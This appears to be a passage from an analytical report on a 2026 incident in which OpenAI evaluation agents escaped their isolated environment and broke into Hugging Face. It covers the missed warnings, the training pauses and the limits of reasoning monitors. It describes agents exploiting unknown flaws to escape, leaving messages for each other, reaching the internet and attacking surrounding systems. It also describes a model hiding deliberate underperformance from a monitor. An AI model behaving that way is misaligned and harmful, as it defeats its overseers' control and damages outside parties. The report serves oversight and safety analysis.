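A detect-then-respond policy requires a developer to run a possibly dangerous model before knowing how dangerous it is. The developer also has to remove some of the safeguards to measure the model's full ability. The danger therefore begins during testing, while most of the safeguards described so far begin at release.

That is largely what happened in July. OpenAI had not extended the protections on its public products to these evaluations. The monitors that read models' reasoning during much of its training and internal coding work did not run on this test. The only barrier was the isolated environment, and the agents got out by using flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. This was a weak arrangement for testing whether models can find and exploit flaws, because a model that does well enough to be dangerous may also be able to escape.

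Safeguards that depend on a planned release would not have helped either, because the internal model was never going to be released. In February, OpenAI recognized that a capable hacking model could cause trouble inside the company, but judged that the risk depended on long-range autonomy, which it could not yet measure well. In July, the agents worked on their attacks for days.

OpenAI also had warnings before the intrusion. In late May, more than six weeks earlier, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity disabled an internal service, and the security team rebuilt it and closed one of the routes the agents had used. But the leaders of that response, who could have stopped the tests, did not know about the messages or understand their importance, and OpenAI restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs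 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

OpenAI believes that its existing tools would have prevented the attack if it had used them. It reran similar tests with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce attempts to compromise the infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI ran both tests after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and the monitors in use in August may have been better than those available in July.

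The outside investigation cannot settle this. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with help from AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out the narrow range of dates OpenAI had set. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said nothing removed was important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

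Their account is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did. OpenAI itself provided the explanation of why it missed the warnings and the claim that better monitoring would have worked.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI stopped the remaining ExploitGym runs and locked away the internal model's weights. It then paused certain training of its most advanced models, including some for Astra, for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation of its research systems. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, 38 days after announcing that it was responsible for the attack. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

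Before such work can run, the company now also requires monitors that read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests. If a severe alert goes off, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

How much of the delay the Critical threshold caused is unclear. OpenAI attributed the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident, and the longer hold gave it time to raise its security requirements after the incident and the findings about Astra. The threshold itself led to the pause in non-compliant work with Astra from 7 August. The release began 27 days after OpenAI announced that pause, and some development continued in between. The episode disrupted OpenAI's work more than its biological designations had, because it interrupted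 training as well as adding safeguards. But the threshold took effect only weeks after a public failure, when OpenAI already had strong reasons to slow down.

OpenAI later shelved a further version, GPT-6.1 Astra, so its response to safety concerns in 2026 went beyond delaying models to withholding one.

### Whether monitoring and tests will stay reliable

Astra did better than Sol in a test based on the incident. OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking tasks and left tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without the usual safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but a test can miss rare behaviour. Zero attempts in 300 tests, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent, or 200 out of 20,000 agents. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system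 card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

The new controls also depend heavily on reading a model's reasoning, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning reveals. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to give worse answers than they could to questions about dangerous subjects, and to hide this. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model could do so.

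Astra hid its ability because OpenAI had instructed it to, and the company found no sign of complex reasoning concealed inside ordinary text. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. This weakens findings that a model is below a threshold, including OpenAI's conclusion that Astra was not yet High in its ability to improve AI systems. The Critical finding is unaffected because it rests on working attacks.
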